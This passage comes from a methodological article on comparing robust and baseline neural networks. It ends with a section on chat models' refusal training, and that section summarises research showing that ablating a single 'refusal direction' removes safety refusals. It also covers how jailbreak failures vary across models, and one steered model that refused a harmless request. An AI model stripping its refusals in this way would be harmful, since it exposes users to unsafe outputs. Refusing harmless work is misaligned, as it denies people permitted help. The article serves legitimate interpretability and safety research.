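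Features that occur together can also make different networks look similar. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects animals by their eyes and another that detects them by their ears. Both will respond to the same photographs, because most animals in photographs have eyes and ears.

Inverted images can separate such features. They are a kind of model metamer, but the search starts from a seed photograph $s$ of a different class than the target photograph $x$, instead of from noise. With $f$ for the network's activations, the search minimises

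$$\frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Ideally, the inverted image contains only the features of the target that this network uses. An inverted image from the first network would have the animal's eyes but not necessarily its ears, so the second network would respond to it differently than to the original photograph.

### The universality dispute

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared networks on inverted images and found much less similarity between architectures than earlier work had suggested. But similarity rose with robustness to adversarial examples, and they concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. If so, a mechanism found in one robust network should often occur in others, and the choice of robust model would matter less.

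Klabunde and colleagues retested whether similarity rises with robustness by comparing networks trained with several attack limits. Besides CKA, they used a measure of how closely one set of activations can be rotated onto the other, a measure of topological structure, and the overlap between each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. On ordinary images, the retest confirmed the trend on ImageNet, but only the neighbour overlap also rose significantly on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class subset of ImageNet. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

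Other measures of how networks respond to input changes support the result for inverted images. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of different architectures are largely insensitive to the same changes. Standard CKA did not show this because it was high for all networks trained in the same way. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant of CKA that is sensitive to small-scale structure, and again found that similarity between architectures rose with the attack limit. Robust networks therefore seem to converge more consistently in the features they respond to than in how they arrange ordinary photographs. This is not very surprising, because adversarial training directly restricts how a network may respond to small changes.

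The failure on CIFAR-10 may also have other causes. The attack limits there went up to only 1, compared with 3 for the other datasets. The networks' clean accuracies also spread out as the limit rose, from a range of 81% to 94% without adversarial training to a range of 57% to 86% at the highest limit, so some networks may have learned the task less well than others. Training with a given limit doesn't guarantee robustness either. On ImageNet, a DenseNet-161 trained with a limit of 1 got only 13.3% right under attack, less than the same architecture trained with a limit of 3.

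If robust networks were universal in a strict sense, they would also make nearly the same predictions. Instead, the share of ordinary images on which two networks chose the same class fell as robustness rose. Lower accuracy makes this harder to interpret, because two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong classes. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the possible range of agreement is

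$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b|$$

The ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had accuracies of 75.8% and 73.7% on ImageNet, so their agreement had to be between 49.5% and 97.9%. The most robust versions had accuracies of 62.8% and 56.8%, which gives a range of 19.6% to 94.0%. If agreement were 75% for the ordinary pair and 65% for the robust pair, for example, the robust pair would have lower agreement but would be further up its possible range, at 61% of the way compared with 53%. Klabunde and colleagues found this pattern in their data, though they note that the lower limit is an unlikely case. Agreement was still far enough below the upper limit to reject strict universality.

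The disagreement seems to arise mostly in the last layer. When the team replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the same activations, the networks agreed more than ordinary networks did, even though accuracy fell. Networks with similar activations can therefore still produce different outputs. CKA between two robust networks was higher for images on which they disagreed than for images on which they agreed.

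Inverted images made from ordinary networks look almost exactly like the seed photograph, while those made from robust networks show parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. If the search also matched the target's activations less closely in the ordinary networks, that alone would make other networks respond differently to the images made from them. Reporting the remaining distance between the image's activations and the target's for each network would show whether this happened.

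### Separate SAEs for each model

Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each model and then compare how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations. The raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, because halving every activation divides the squared error by four. Explained variance, for which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formula, corrects for this:

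$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector and $\hat h$ its reconstruction. In this invented example, the robust model's activations are half as large as the ordinary model's:

| | Variance of activations | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 | 20 | 80% |
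| Robust model | 25 | 7.5 | 70% |

The SAE captures a smaller share of the robust model's activations, even though the raw error makes them look much easier to reconstruct. If errors are not rescaled, activations that are just 1.3% smaller are enough to lower the error by 2.65%, the same gap as between Elimadi's two GPT-2 models.

Explained variance can also be misleading when one model has an outlier feature. If a single component accounts for 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only that component still scores 90%. Recalculating without the component shows how well the SAE captures the rest.

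The features are also hard to match. Feature 417 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 417 in another. If both models started from the same checkpoint, one can look for features with similar directions, but independently trained models may use different directions for the same thing. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post by an independent researcher, reports that an SAE trained on one small language model gave a negative reconstruction score on a copy trained from different starting weights. If this score is explained variance, the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation every time. Some studies of chat models avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models.

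Citing earlier work, Korznikov and colleagues note that SAEs are also highly sensitive to their starting weights. If a feature appears in the robust model's SAE but not in the ordinary model's, the difference may therefore be due only to the random starting weights. Training several SAEs on each model, each with different starting weights, shows which features appear regularly.

Some features may be missing from every SAE. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some of which were active much more often than others. Three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. If adversarial training makes a feature less frequent, an SAE could therefore fail to find it even though the robust model still has it. In the comparison, the feature would then appear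 to be lost when only its frequency had changed.

### Random weights as a floor

A good score for an SAE may not depend on anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for a sample of SAE features, then used each one to judge which words in a text activate the feature. In the larger models, these explanations worked about as well for random weights as for trained ones. Explained variance was also often similar.

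Features from a random network can get good explanation scores because even a random network gives different activations to different words, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is the logarithm of an effective number of tokens. That number is calculated in the same way as Bereska and colleagues' effective number of features. A feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it usually stayed lower. Two models with equal explanation scores can therefore differ in the kind of features their SAEs find.

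A researcher comparing a robust model with its baseline should randomise each model separately, keeping the original size of its weights. Heap and colleagues found that a trained model was more similar to random models with its weight sizes than to itself before training. Robustness training may change the size of the weights, so one random model might not be a fair control for both. Suppose the robust model scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.75, but their randomised copies score 0.78 and 0.73. The randomised copies, which have no learned features, then show the same difference of 0.05.

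Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour through its features, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A gap of a few hundredths between two models' SAEs is therefore weak evidence that the models' features differ in quality.

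### SAEs on altered inputs

Studying robustness often requires examining activations on altered inputs, but researchers usually train and test SAEs on normal ones. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. They used SAEs and transcoders, which reproduce what one part of a layer computes instead of the activations themselves. The table shows the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features across the two lists, averaged over layers.

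| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Gemma's features look far more stable than GPT-2's when measured with SAEs, but less stable when measured with transcoders. A study that used only one of these tools could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is more stable internally. Some changes in the features are also real, because the models respond to the new word in an altered input. Measuring reconstruction on both the original and altered inputs helps separate these changes from errors introduced by the tool. If SAE explained variance falls sharply on altered inputs for only one model, a difference between the two models' features on those inputs could come from the SAE rather than the models.

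### Checks to run first

A researcher can test whether a score depends on scale by doubling all the activations in a layer and halving the weights applied to them. In a network with ReLU activation functions, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, this doesn't change the outputs. If the score changes, it is not safe to compare across models whose activations differ in size. Raw SAE error fails this test because it quadruples when the SAE is rescaled to match the activations, while CKA passes.

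The tool should also give the right answer when the answer is known. One can train a robust and an ordinary network on data such as BlockMNIST, blank out parts of the input to confirm that both networks rely on the same part, and then apply the tool. If the tool indicates that they rely on different parts, a similar difference on photographs is not convincing.

For the real pair, both models should receive the same inputs, limited where possible to those that both handle correctly. The researcher should report how well each step of the measurement worked on each model, using measures such as the SAE's explained variance, the distance left after inversion, or the success of the attack used to find a boundary. If a step worked much better on one model, she can weaken it on that model until it works about equally well on both, for instance by stopping the inversion early, and see whether the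 difference between the models remains.

A second tool should have different weaknesses from the first. After comparing gradient maps, for example, one can hide parts of each picture and measure how each network's output changes. If the networks differ only in their gradient maps, the finding is about how they respond to very small changes in the picture, not which parts of it they use.

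## Telling a real difference from chance and a cause from a by-product

Even when a robust model and its baseline are closely matched, and the tool works equally well on both, a difference between their internals may be due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different internals and even different robustness. If the difference recurs in every pair of robust and baseline models trained with different seeds, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference may still be a by-product that does nothing to make the model robust.

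### Robust and non-robust copies from one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary test pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

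The team then used HANS, a test set whose sentence pairs can mislead a model that relies on shallow cues such as word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not follow from it. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. A general tendency to answer "does not follow" is unlikely to explain this range, because every copy got at least 93% right when the words overlapped and the second sentence did follow.

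The best and worst copies are unusually closely matched. They share the same architecture, data, objective and number of updates, and their ordinary accuracies differ by at most 1.2 points. But the better copy is robust only compared with the worse one, since guessing would give 50%. No copy got more than 4% right on misleading passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". Because neither copy received a robustness treatment, comparing such a pair can show which internal properties accompany robustness, but not what robustness training does.

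Picking the best and worst of many runs also exaggerates the gap between them, because part of the gap comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but this would have been about 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. A researcher who selects a pair by its scores should therefore confirm the gap on new examples. The gap on HANS is too large to come from this source alone, since the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points on a test with 1,000 independent questions.

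Recent language models vary between seeds too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of 12 to 18 across five seeds on three language tasks (standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points). No seed was consistently the best. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy, larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. But all three runs scored perfectly on a measure of whether the model's written reasoning was in Greek. The variation in accuracy between seeds is therefore a poor guide to the variation in some internal property X, which has to be measured separately.

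### Two groups among the hundred copies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared McCoy's copies by mixing their weights. For two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the mixtures are

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

A barrier separates two copies if the loss rises along the line between them. There were hardly any barriers among copies that did well on the misleading overlap pairs, or among copies that did badly, but the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs usually rose between a good copy and a bad one. For every two copies, the team calculated the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then used these heights to sort the copies into two clusters.

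| Cluster | Copies | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Misleading overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The copies in the smaller cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one use its structure. Using structure can also mislead a model, because a sentence doesn't always imply the clauses it contains. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". Copies that did well on such pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, so a researcher who used this part of HANS to choose the robust model could have swapped the robust and non-robust labels.

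The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy by half a percentage point, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation within each cluster. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the clusters by ordinary accuracy instead. A more closely matched comparison would use only those copies from the larger cluster that score no more than 84.2%, the highest accuracy in the smaller one.

Close pairs like these aren't always available. The copies also formed two clusters on a task about duplicate questions, but on a task about grammatical sentences, only one of 48 was separate from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did better on the misleading pairs and formed no clear clusters.

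### The sample size is the number of trained models

Once a researcher has a pair, she can easily test both models on thousands of inputs. This measures the difference between those two models precisely, but it says almost nothing about whether another pair would differ in the same way. Suppose she trains $n$ robust and $n$ non-robust models and measures X in each on $m$ separate inputs. If X varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and between inputs with $\sigma_{\text{input}}$, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

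$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{nm}\right)}$$

If the standard deviation is $\sigma_{\text{run}}=5$ between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{input}}=20$ between inputs, comparing one robust model with one non-robust model on 10,000 inputs gives a standard error of 7.1 for the difference between them. A difference of 5 is then only 0.7 standard errors. A researcher who ignores the variation between runs will calculate a standard error of 0.28 and mistake the same difference for almost 18 standard errors. Using a hundred times as many inputs leaves the standard error at 7.1, while training six models of each kind lowers it to 2.9.

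The sign test is a simple way to judge a small number of pairs. Each pair consists of a robust model and its own baseline, and no model belongs to two pairs. If robustness training had no effect on X, either member of a pair would be equally likely to have more of it. The probability that all $n$ pairs would differ in the same direction, whichever direction that is, would be

$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n$$

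| Pairs that all agree | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

Four unanimous pairs are not enough for a sign test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but six are. If one pair disagrees, it takes nine pairs (p = 0.039), because seven out of eight gives p = 0.070. The sign test ignores the size of the differences. A t-test uses it and can give a lower p-value with four pairs, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and four values are too few to check that.

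Comparisons that share a model don't count separately. Elimadi compared all six adversarial GPT-2 models with the same standard run, so their smaller circuits at 90% faithfulness count as only one agreeing pair. A second pair, trained on different text, brings the total to two, which gives p = 0.5. The dose series provides other evidence, but it doesn't add independent repetitions.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared every pair of models among the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's copies. They calculated confidence intervals from these 190 comparisons. Each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model affects 19 results, and the intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling models instead of comparisons would give more realistic intervals. Twenty models are still enough to show a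 clear separation between the groups.

### Models that share a history

Separately trained models may also share something that makes their results alike. McCoy's hundred copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so they show only how much fine-tuning varies. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repeating the pretraining too would produce even more variation. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same caution about its own runs, which vary the seed of the last training stage but share the result of the earlier ones.

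Several runs from one checkpoint can show that a training method produces an effect in that checkpoint, but a claim about language models generally requires several checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable ones from ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data, so they can't show what would happen with different text.

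Shared data limit the evidence on CLIP in the same way. The 16 robust CLIP models that Crabbé and colleagues studied were trained on six datasets. Five were trained on OpenAI's pictures, and two of the datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B, come from the same project. The non-robust models trained from scratch all used ImageNet pictures, with labels or captions. If the training data determine whether a model has outlier features, the comparison includes at most seven independent cases, only one of them non-robust. Even if ImageNet were the only one of the seven datasets that didn't produce outlier features, it would be the exception by chance one time in seven (p = 0.14).

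### Removing parts of a model

Repeating a comparison often enough can rule out chance, but showing that X makes a model robust requires an intervention, such as ablation. Ablation removes X, for example by setting a direction in the activations to zero. If accuracy then falls on altered inputs but hardly changes on ordinary ones, the model relies on X for its robustness. If accuracy falls equally on both, X may simply be necessary for the task. If neither changes, X may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for its loss. Removing random directions of similar size shows how much damage any ablation would do.

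Pruning removes many parts of a model at once, usually starting with the least important, to test how much the model can do without. Crabbé's team pruned the classifier matrix of their robust CLIP models. They ranked the matrix's directions by singular value, which measures each direction's effect on the class scores, and set the smallest values to zero. Removing 80% of the directions had no substantial effect on ordinary accuracy or effective robustness. The team at first concluded that the remaining 20% explain the models' high robustness, and this interpretation remains in an appendix of the revised paper.

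The result shows that the robust models can do without most of their directions. But a classifier might tolerate this loss simply because it has more directions than it needs, so the team had to prune less robust models too. Fine-tuned CLIP models and classifiers trained only on ImageNet also kept nearly all their performance after losing 80% of their directions. Tolerating this much pruning is therefore not a sign of robustness. The main text of the revision mentions only "weak evidence" from pruning, and only for the idea that models with outlier features are easier to prune.

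When the team removed more than 80%, though, the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers fell faster than that of the CLIP models. Crabbé and colleagues take this as a further sign that the CLIP models' privileged directions matter for their performance. But these classifiers also differ from the CLIP models in having learned from labels. Pruning the non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions would show whether the slower decline is specific to robust models or common to CLIP models in general, but the team's pruning experiments don't include them.

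Pruning the least important directions also can't show what the important ones do. The remaining 20% support ordinary classification as well as robustness. To isolate their effect on robustness, one would have to remove some of them and check whether accuracy on shifted pictures falls more than the loss of ordinary accuracy predicts.

### Mixing the weights of a robust and a less robust model

Crabbé's team also mixed the weights of each robust CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned version in varying proportions. The resulting series of models can be used to check whether an internal property changes along with robustness. For models trained on OpenAI's or LAION's images, effective robustness and kurtosis (the measure of outlier features) both fell gradually towards the fine-tuned end.

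This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning changes many things at once, and mixing reverses them all together. Suppose effective robustness falls from 20 points to 8 between the two ends, while kurtosis falls from 15 to 4. If both change in proportion to $\alpha$, then

$$\text{robustness}=20-12\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{kurtosis}=15-11\alpha$$

and their correlation is exactly 1, even if neither has any influence on the other. Anything else that fine-tuning changes steadily would correlate just as well. Ten mixtures of the same two models are also not ten independent observations, because they all depend on the same fine-tuning run.

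The concept count is a real example. It also fell steadily along the mixtures, and in the appendix on this experiment, the team calls both measures good proxies for effective robustness. But the team rejected the concept count after finding high counts in non-robust CLIP models. Tracking robustness along a line between two models therefore did not show which measure would remain a good indicator when baselines were added.

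For CLIP models trained on YFCC or CC-12M, another captioned collection, effective robustness rose until $\alpha=0.4$ and then fell. Kurtosis began to change substantially only after that point. Steady drift would explain this shared timing less easily than it would explain two straight-line trends, but the concept count also began to change substantially only after that point. Testing whether outlier features themselves matter would require shrinking them in a robust model without changing anything else, then measuring its robustness.

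### Moving activations between models

Researchers can also connect the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, a method called stitching. Brown's team did this with McCoy's copies of BERT. The copies came from the same checkpoint, so their activations were similar enough to pass from one to another unchanged. Joining a good copy to a bad one early in the network kept accuracy on the ordinary MNLI task almost as high as an intact model's. Accuracy fell significantly when the join was more than three quarters of the way through, although joining two good copies or two bad copies there still worked. CKA, too, separated the good copies from the bad ones only in the late layers.

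The copies therefore seem to build similar features in their early layers and diverge in the late ones. But Brown and colleagues measured the stitched models' accuracy only on ordinary sentence pairs, which shows where good and bad copies become incompatible but not necessarily where the good ones get their robustness. Testing the same stitched models on HANS could settle this. The late layers would be responsible if a bad copy's early layers joined to a good copy's late layers did as well as the good copy, and the reverse combination did as badly as the bad copy.

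Models that don't start from the same checkpoint usually need a small trained layer to translate between them, and this layer can hide a difference. Suppose the first network recognises cows by the grass around them and the second by their shape. On ordinary photographs, the connecting layer can learn to turn "grass" into the second network's signal for "cow". The combined network will be accurate, so the two networks will look alike even though they rely on different cues.

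*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) addresses this by training the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's own response to inputs that are in effect model metamers of the first. If a metamer contains the signs of grass that the first network detects but no cow shape, the second network will not respond as it would to a cow, so the layer can't learn the false translation. With this method, robust and non-robust image classifiers turned out to be less similar than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

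Metamers of non-robust networks are usually unrecognizable to other networks as well, so this method may give low similarity even between two non-robust networks. The comparison with a robust network therefore needs a reference value, such as the similarity between two non-robust networks that differ only in their random seed.

### Why interventions don't replace the baseline

If ablating X makes a robust model fail on altered inputs, a baseline may seem unnecessary, because the experiment has already shown that X matters. This is correct for the claim that this particular model relies on X. But researchers usually want to explain why one model is robust and another isn't, and for that they need to know what X does in the other model. In this invented example, the ablation has the same effect on the robust model in both cases:

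| | Ordinary inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 80% | 60% |
| Robust model without X | 79% | 40% |
| Baseline | 80% | 30% |
| Baseline without X, case A | 79% | 10% |
| Baseline without X, case B | 79% | 29% |

In case A, removing X makes both models lose 20 points on altered inputs, and the gap between them stays at 30 points. X helps both models equally, so it doesn't explain why one does better. In case B, the baseline hardly uses X, and removing X from both models shrinks the gap from 30 points to 11, so X accounts for much of the difference. A researcher who examined only the robust model could not tell these cases apart.

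The baseline's accuracy on altered inputs must be high enough to fall, though. If it were only 3%, it could not drop 20 points however much the baseline relied on X. A milder alteration, on which the baseline still gets a fair share right, makes the comparison more informative.

A baseline also allows the opposite experiment, adding X to a model that lacks it. If the non-robust model then becomes more robust, and adding an unrelated direction of the same size has no such effect, X can produce robustness in that model. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the rest of the baseline never learned to use X. The researcher could briefly train the later layers after adding X so that they could learn to use it, but would then need to compare the result with a copy given the same extra training without X.

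## Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests

A chat model begins as a pretrained model, or base model, which has only learned to predict how a text continues. Its developer then fine-tunes it on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a harmful request. The developer may also add a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model would normally refuse to give. Each stage changes several things in the model at once, and outsiders may have access only to the final model.

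Chat models can be robust to changes in the prompt, such as rewording, or to changes in their activations, which an attacker can make only with access to the weights. A model may be robust to one kind of change but not the other.

### Four baselines and what they leave open

| Baseline | What it shares with the defended model | What differs besides the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Its pretrained model | Architecture, pretraining run | Ability to hold a conversation, style of answers, all later training |
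| The same chat model before the defence | Nearly all of its training | Number of updates, exposure to the fine-tuning data |
| A copy fine-tuned equally long on harmless data | Number of updates as well | Topics and refusals in the data, often compute |
| Another developer's model | Perhaps its size and general design | Almost everything else |

The pretrained model is often the easiest baseline to find, but it differs from a chat model in far more than safety. For example, a feature that is active at the start of every refusal in the chat model and missing from the pretrained model may only mark the start of the assistant's reply. If so, a chat model trained only to give cooking advice would also have the feature.

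Using the same chat model from before the defence rules this out, but that model has had fewer training updates. Fine-tuning a copy of it for equally long on harmless conversations corrects the mismatch. This can itself change how often the model refuses, so one has to measure the copy's refusals before using it. The copy also hasn't been trained on the harmful requests in the defended model's training data. A better control for measuring the effect of adversarial attacks during training is a model trained on the same requests and refusals with the attack size set to zero.

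Another developer's model is the weakest match, and a different pretraining run alone can make it unsuitable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, which another project had pretrained on 25 different selections of data, three models per selection. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They collected 20 answers from every resulting model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. For each pair of models, they correlated these rates across prompts.

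Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. To correct for this, the team divided the measured correlation $r$ by a term for the reliability $\rho$ of each model's rates, which is the correlation expected between two separate measurements of the same model:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

If the measured correlation is 0.77 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.81.

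| What the two models share besides their safety training | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A model pretrained separately on the same data is therefore hardly a closer match than one pretrained on different data. The team even repeated one pretraining run on other hardware with the same starting weights and data order. Models from the original run and its repetitions had an average correlation of only 0.844, so the small numerical differences between GPU runs are enough to give a model different weaknesses. If a defended model and a baseline from another pretraining run fail on different jailbreaks, the defence may not be the reason.

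The selection of data explained 49% of the variance in the average failure rate, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety examples 19%. An automatic judge identified refusals, and correcting for those it missed lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels for 1,200 answers from four models still showed higher agreement between models from the same pretraining run. The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

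### One direction for refusal

Most studies of refusal start from a result by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Ablating this direction nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, while the model's loss on general text rose only from 2.348 to 2.362. Adding the direction caused models to refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical.

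Researchers disagree about whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists rival accounts, including a cone of several dimensions and a set of perpendicular directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. But adding any of these directions led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The refusal direction therefore depends partly on the prompts used to compute it, so a comparison of two models should use the same prompts for both.

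The ablations show that these chat models rely on the direction when they refuse. They don't show that safety training created it.

### Refusal in pretrained models

Arditi's team made a first comparison of this kind in an appendix. They ran the pretrained versions of four chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the activations with each chat model's refusal direction. The pretrained models' activations aligned with that direction much more for harmful instructions than for harmless ones. The team concluded that safety training repurposes a direction that already exists.

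This shows that pretrained models distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, but not that they use the distinction to refuse. Telling bomb-making from health tips can help a model predict text even if it never refuses anything.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) put 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models in a conversational format. The pretrained models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. The team then intervened on the pretrained models' activations. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the refusal direction removed nearly all refusals, and adding it raised the refusal rate above 88%, even when the direction came from the chat model.

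For these two models, the evidence therefore supports the claim that chat training makes an existing refusal mechanism act more often, but not the stronger claim that safety training creates it. In the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, adding a refusal direction still produced refusals in the pretrained version, but ablating it did not remove them. The direction from the pretrained model's own activations often led it to say that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. In the chat version, ablation worked only with the direction computed from that version's own activations. Chat training may well have created something new in this model.

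Some of this study's "pretrained" baselines may already have had some of the training they are supposed to lack. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety, and Qwen 2's data included synthetic text and instructions with answers, so Qwen 1.5's may have too. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also came out after ChatGPT, so its refusals could have ended up in their training text. LLaMA 1 was trained on older data and still refused about half of the harmful requests, so text from ChatGPT can't be the only source of refusals in pretrained models. However, the differences between LLaMA 1's behaviour and the newer models' could also be due to its lower ability.

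Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reports that the pretrained Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt first described a polite assistant. Many of those refusals were again claims of inability. The scoring counted openings such as "I cannot" as refusals, but a model may use them because it doesn't know how to help. A useful baseline measurement would separate such answers from refusals made because the request is harmful.

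Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model, through its released training stages. The pretrained version refused little, and ablating its refusal direction changed almost nothing. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals. Ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't produce, so this difference doesn't show that fine-tuning created the mechanism. An informative test would add the fine-tuned model's direction to the pretrained one. If the pretrained model then refused, its later layers could already turn that signal into a refusal. The stages also differ in data and objective, so Labunets does not attribute the change to any single one.

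Some models are deliberately made robust during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares an ordinary pretrained model with two whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreak attempts succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against the other two. A researcher who used either of those two as the "untrained" baseline would underestimate the effect of safety training.

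### The wording of the refusals

Labunets also found a confounder that affects comparisons between chat models. If nearly all the refusals in the training data begin with the same word, training pushes the activations for many different requests in a similar direction. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that begin with word $k$, out of $N$ in total. The variety of openings can then be measured as

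$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

It is 1 if all 40 refusals begin with "I" and 8 if eight openings occur five times each. If 20 refusals begin with "I" and the other 20 each have a different opening, it is only 2.

Labunets tested the effect of varied refusal openings by fine-tuning copies of the OLMo chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions. Ablating a single direction reduced refusals less in copies trained on more varied openings. Two chat models may therefore withstand ablation differently because one developer wrote more varied refusals, even if their defences are otherwise the same.

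This is a dose series with matched refusal rates, and every copy received the same harmless requests, so neither harmful topics nor a different willingness to refuse explains the trend. The copies needed different numbers of updates to reach 60%, which could contribute to the trend. Also training them all for the same number of updates would show how much this matters.

### Three versions of one Llama model

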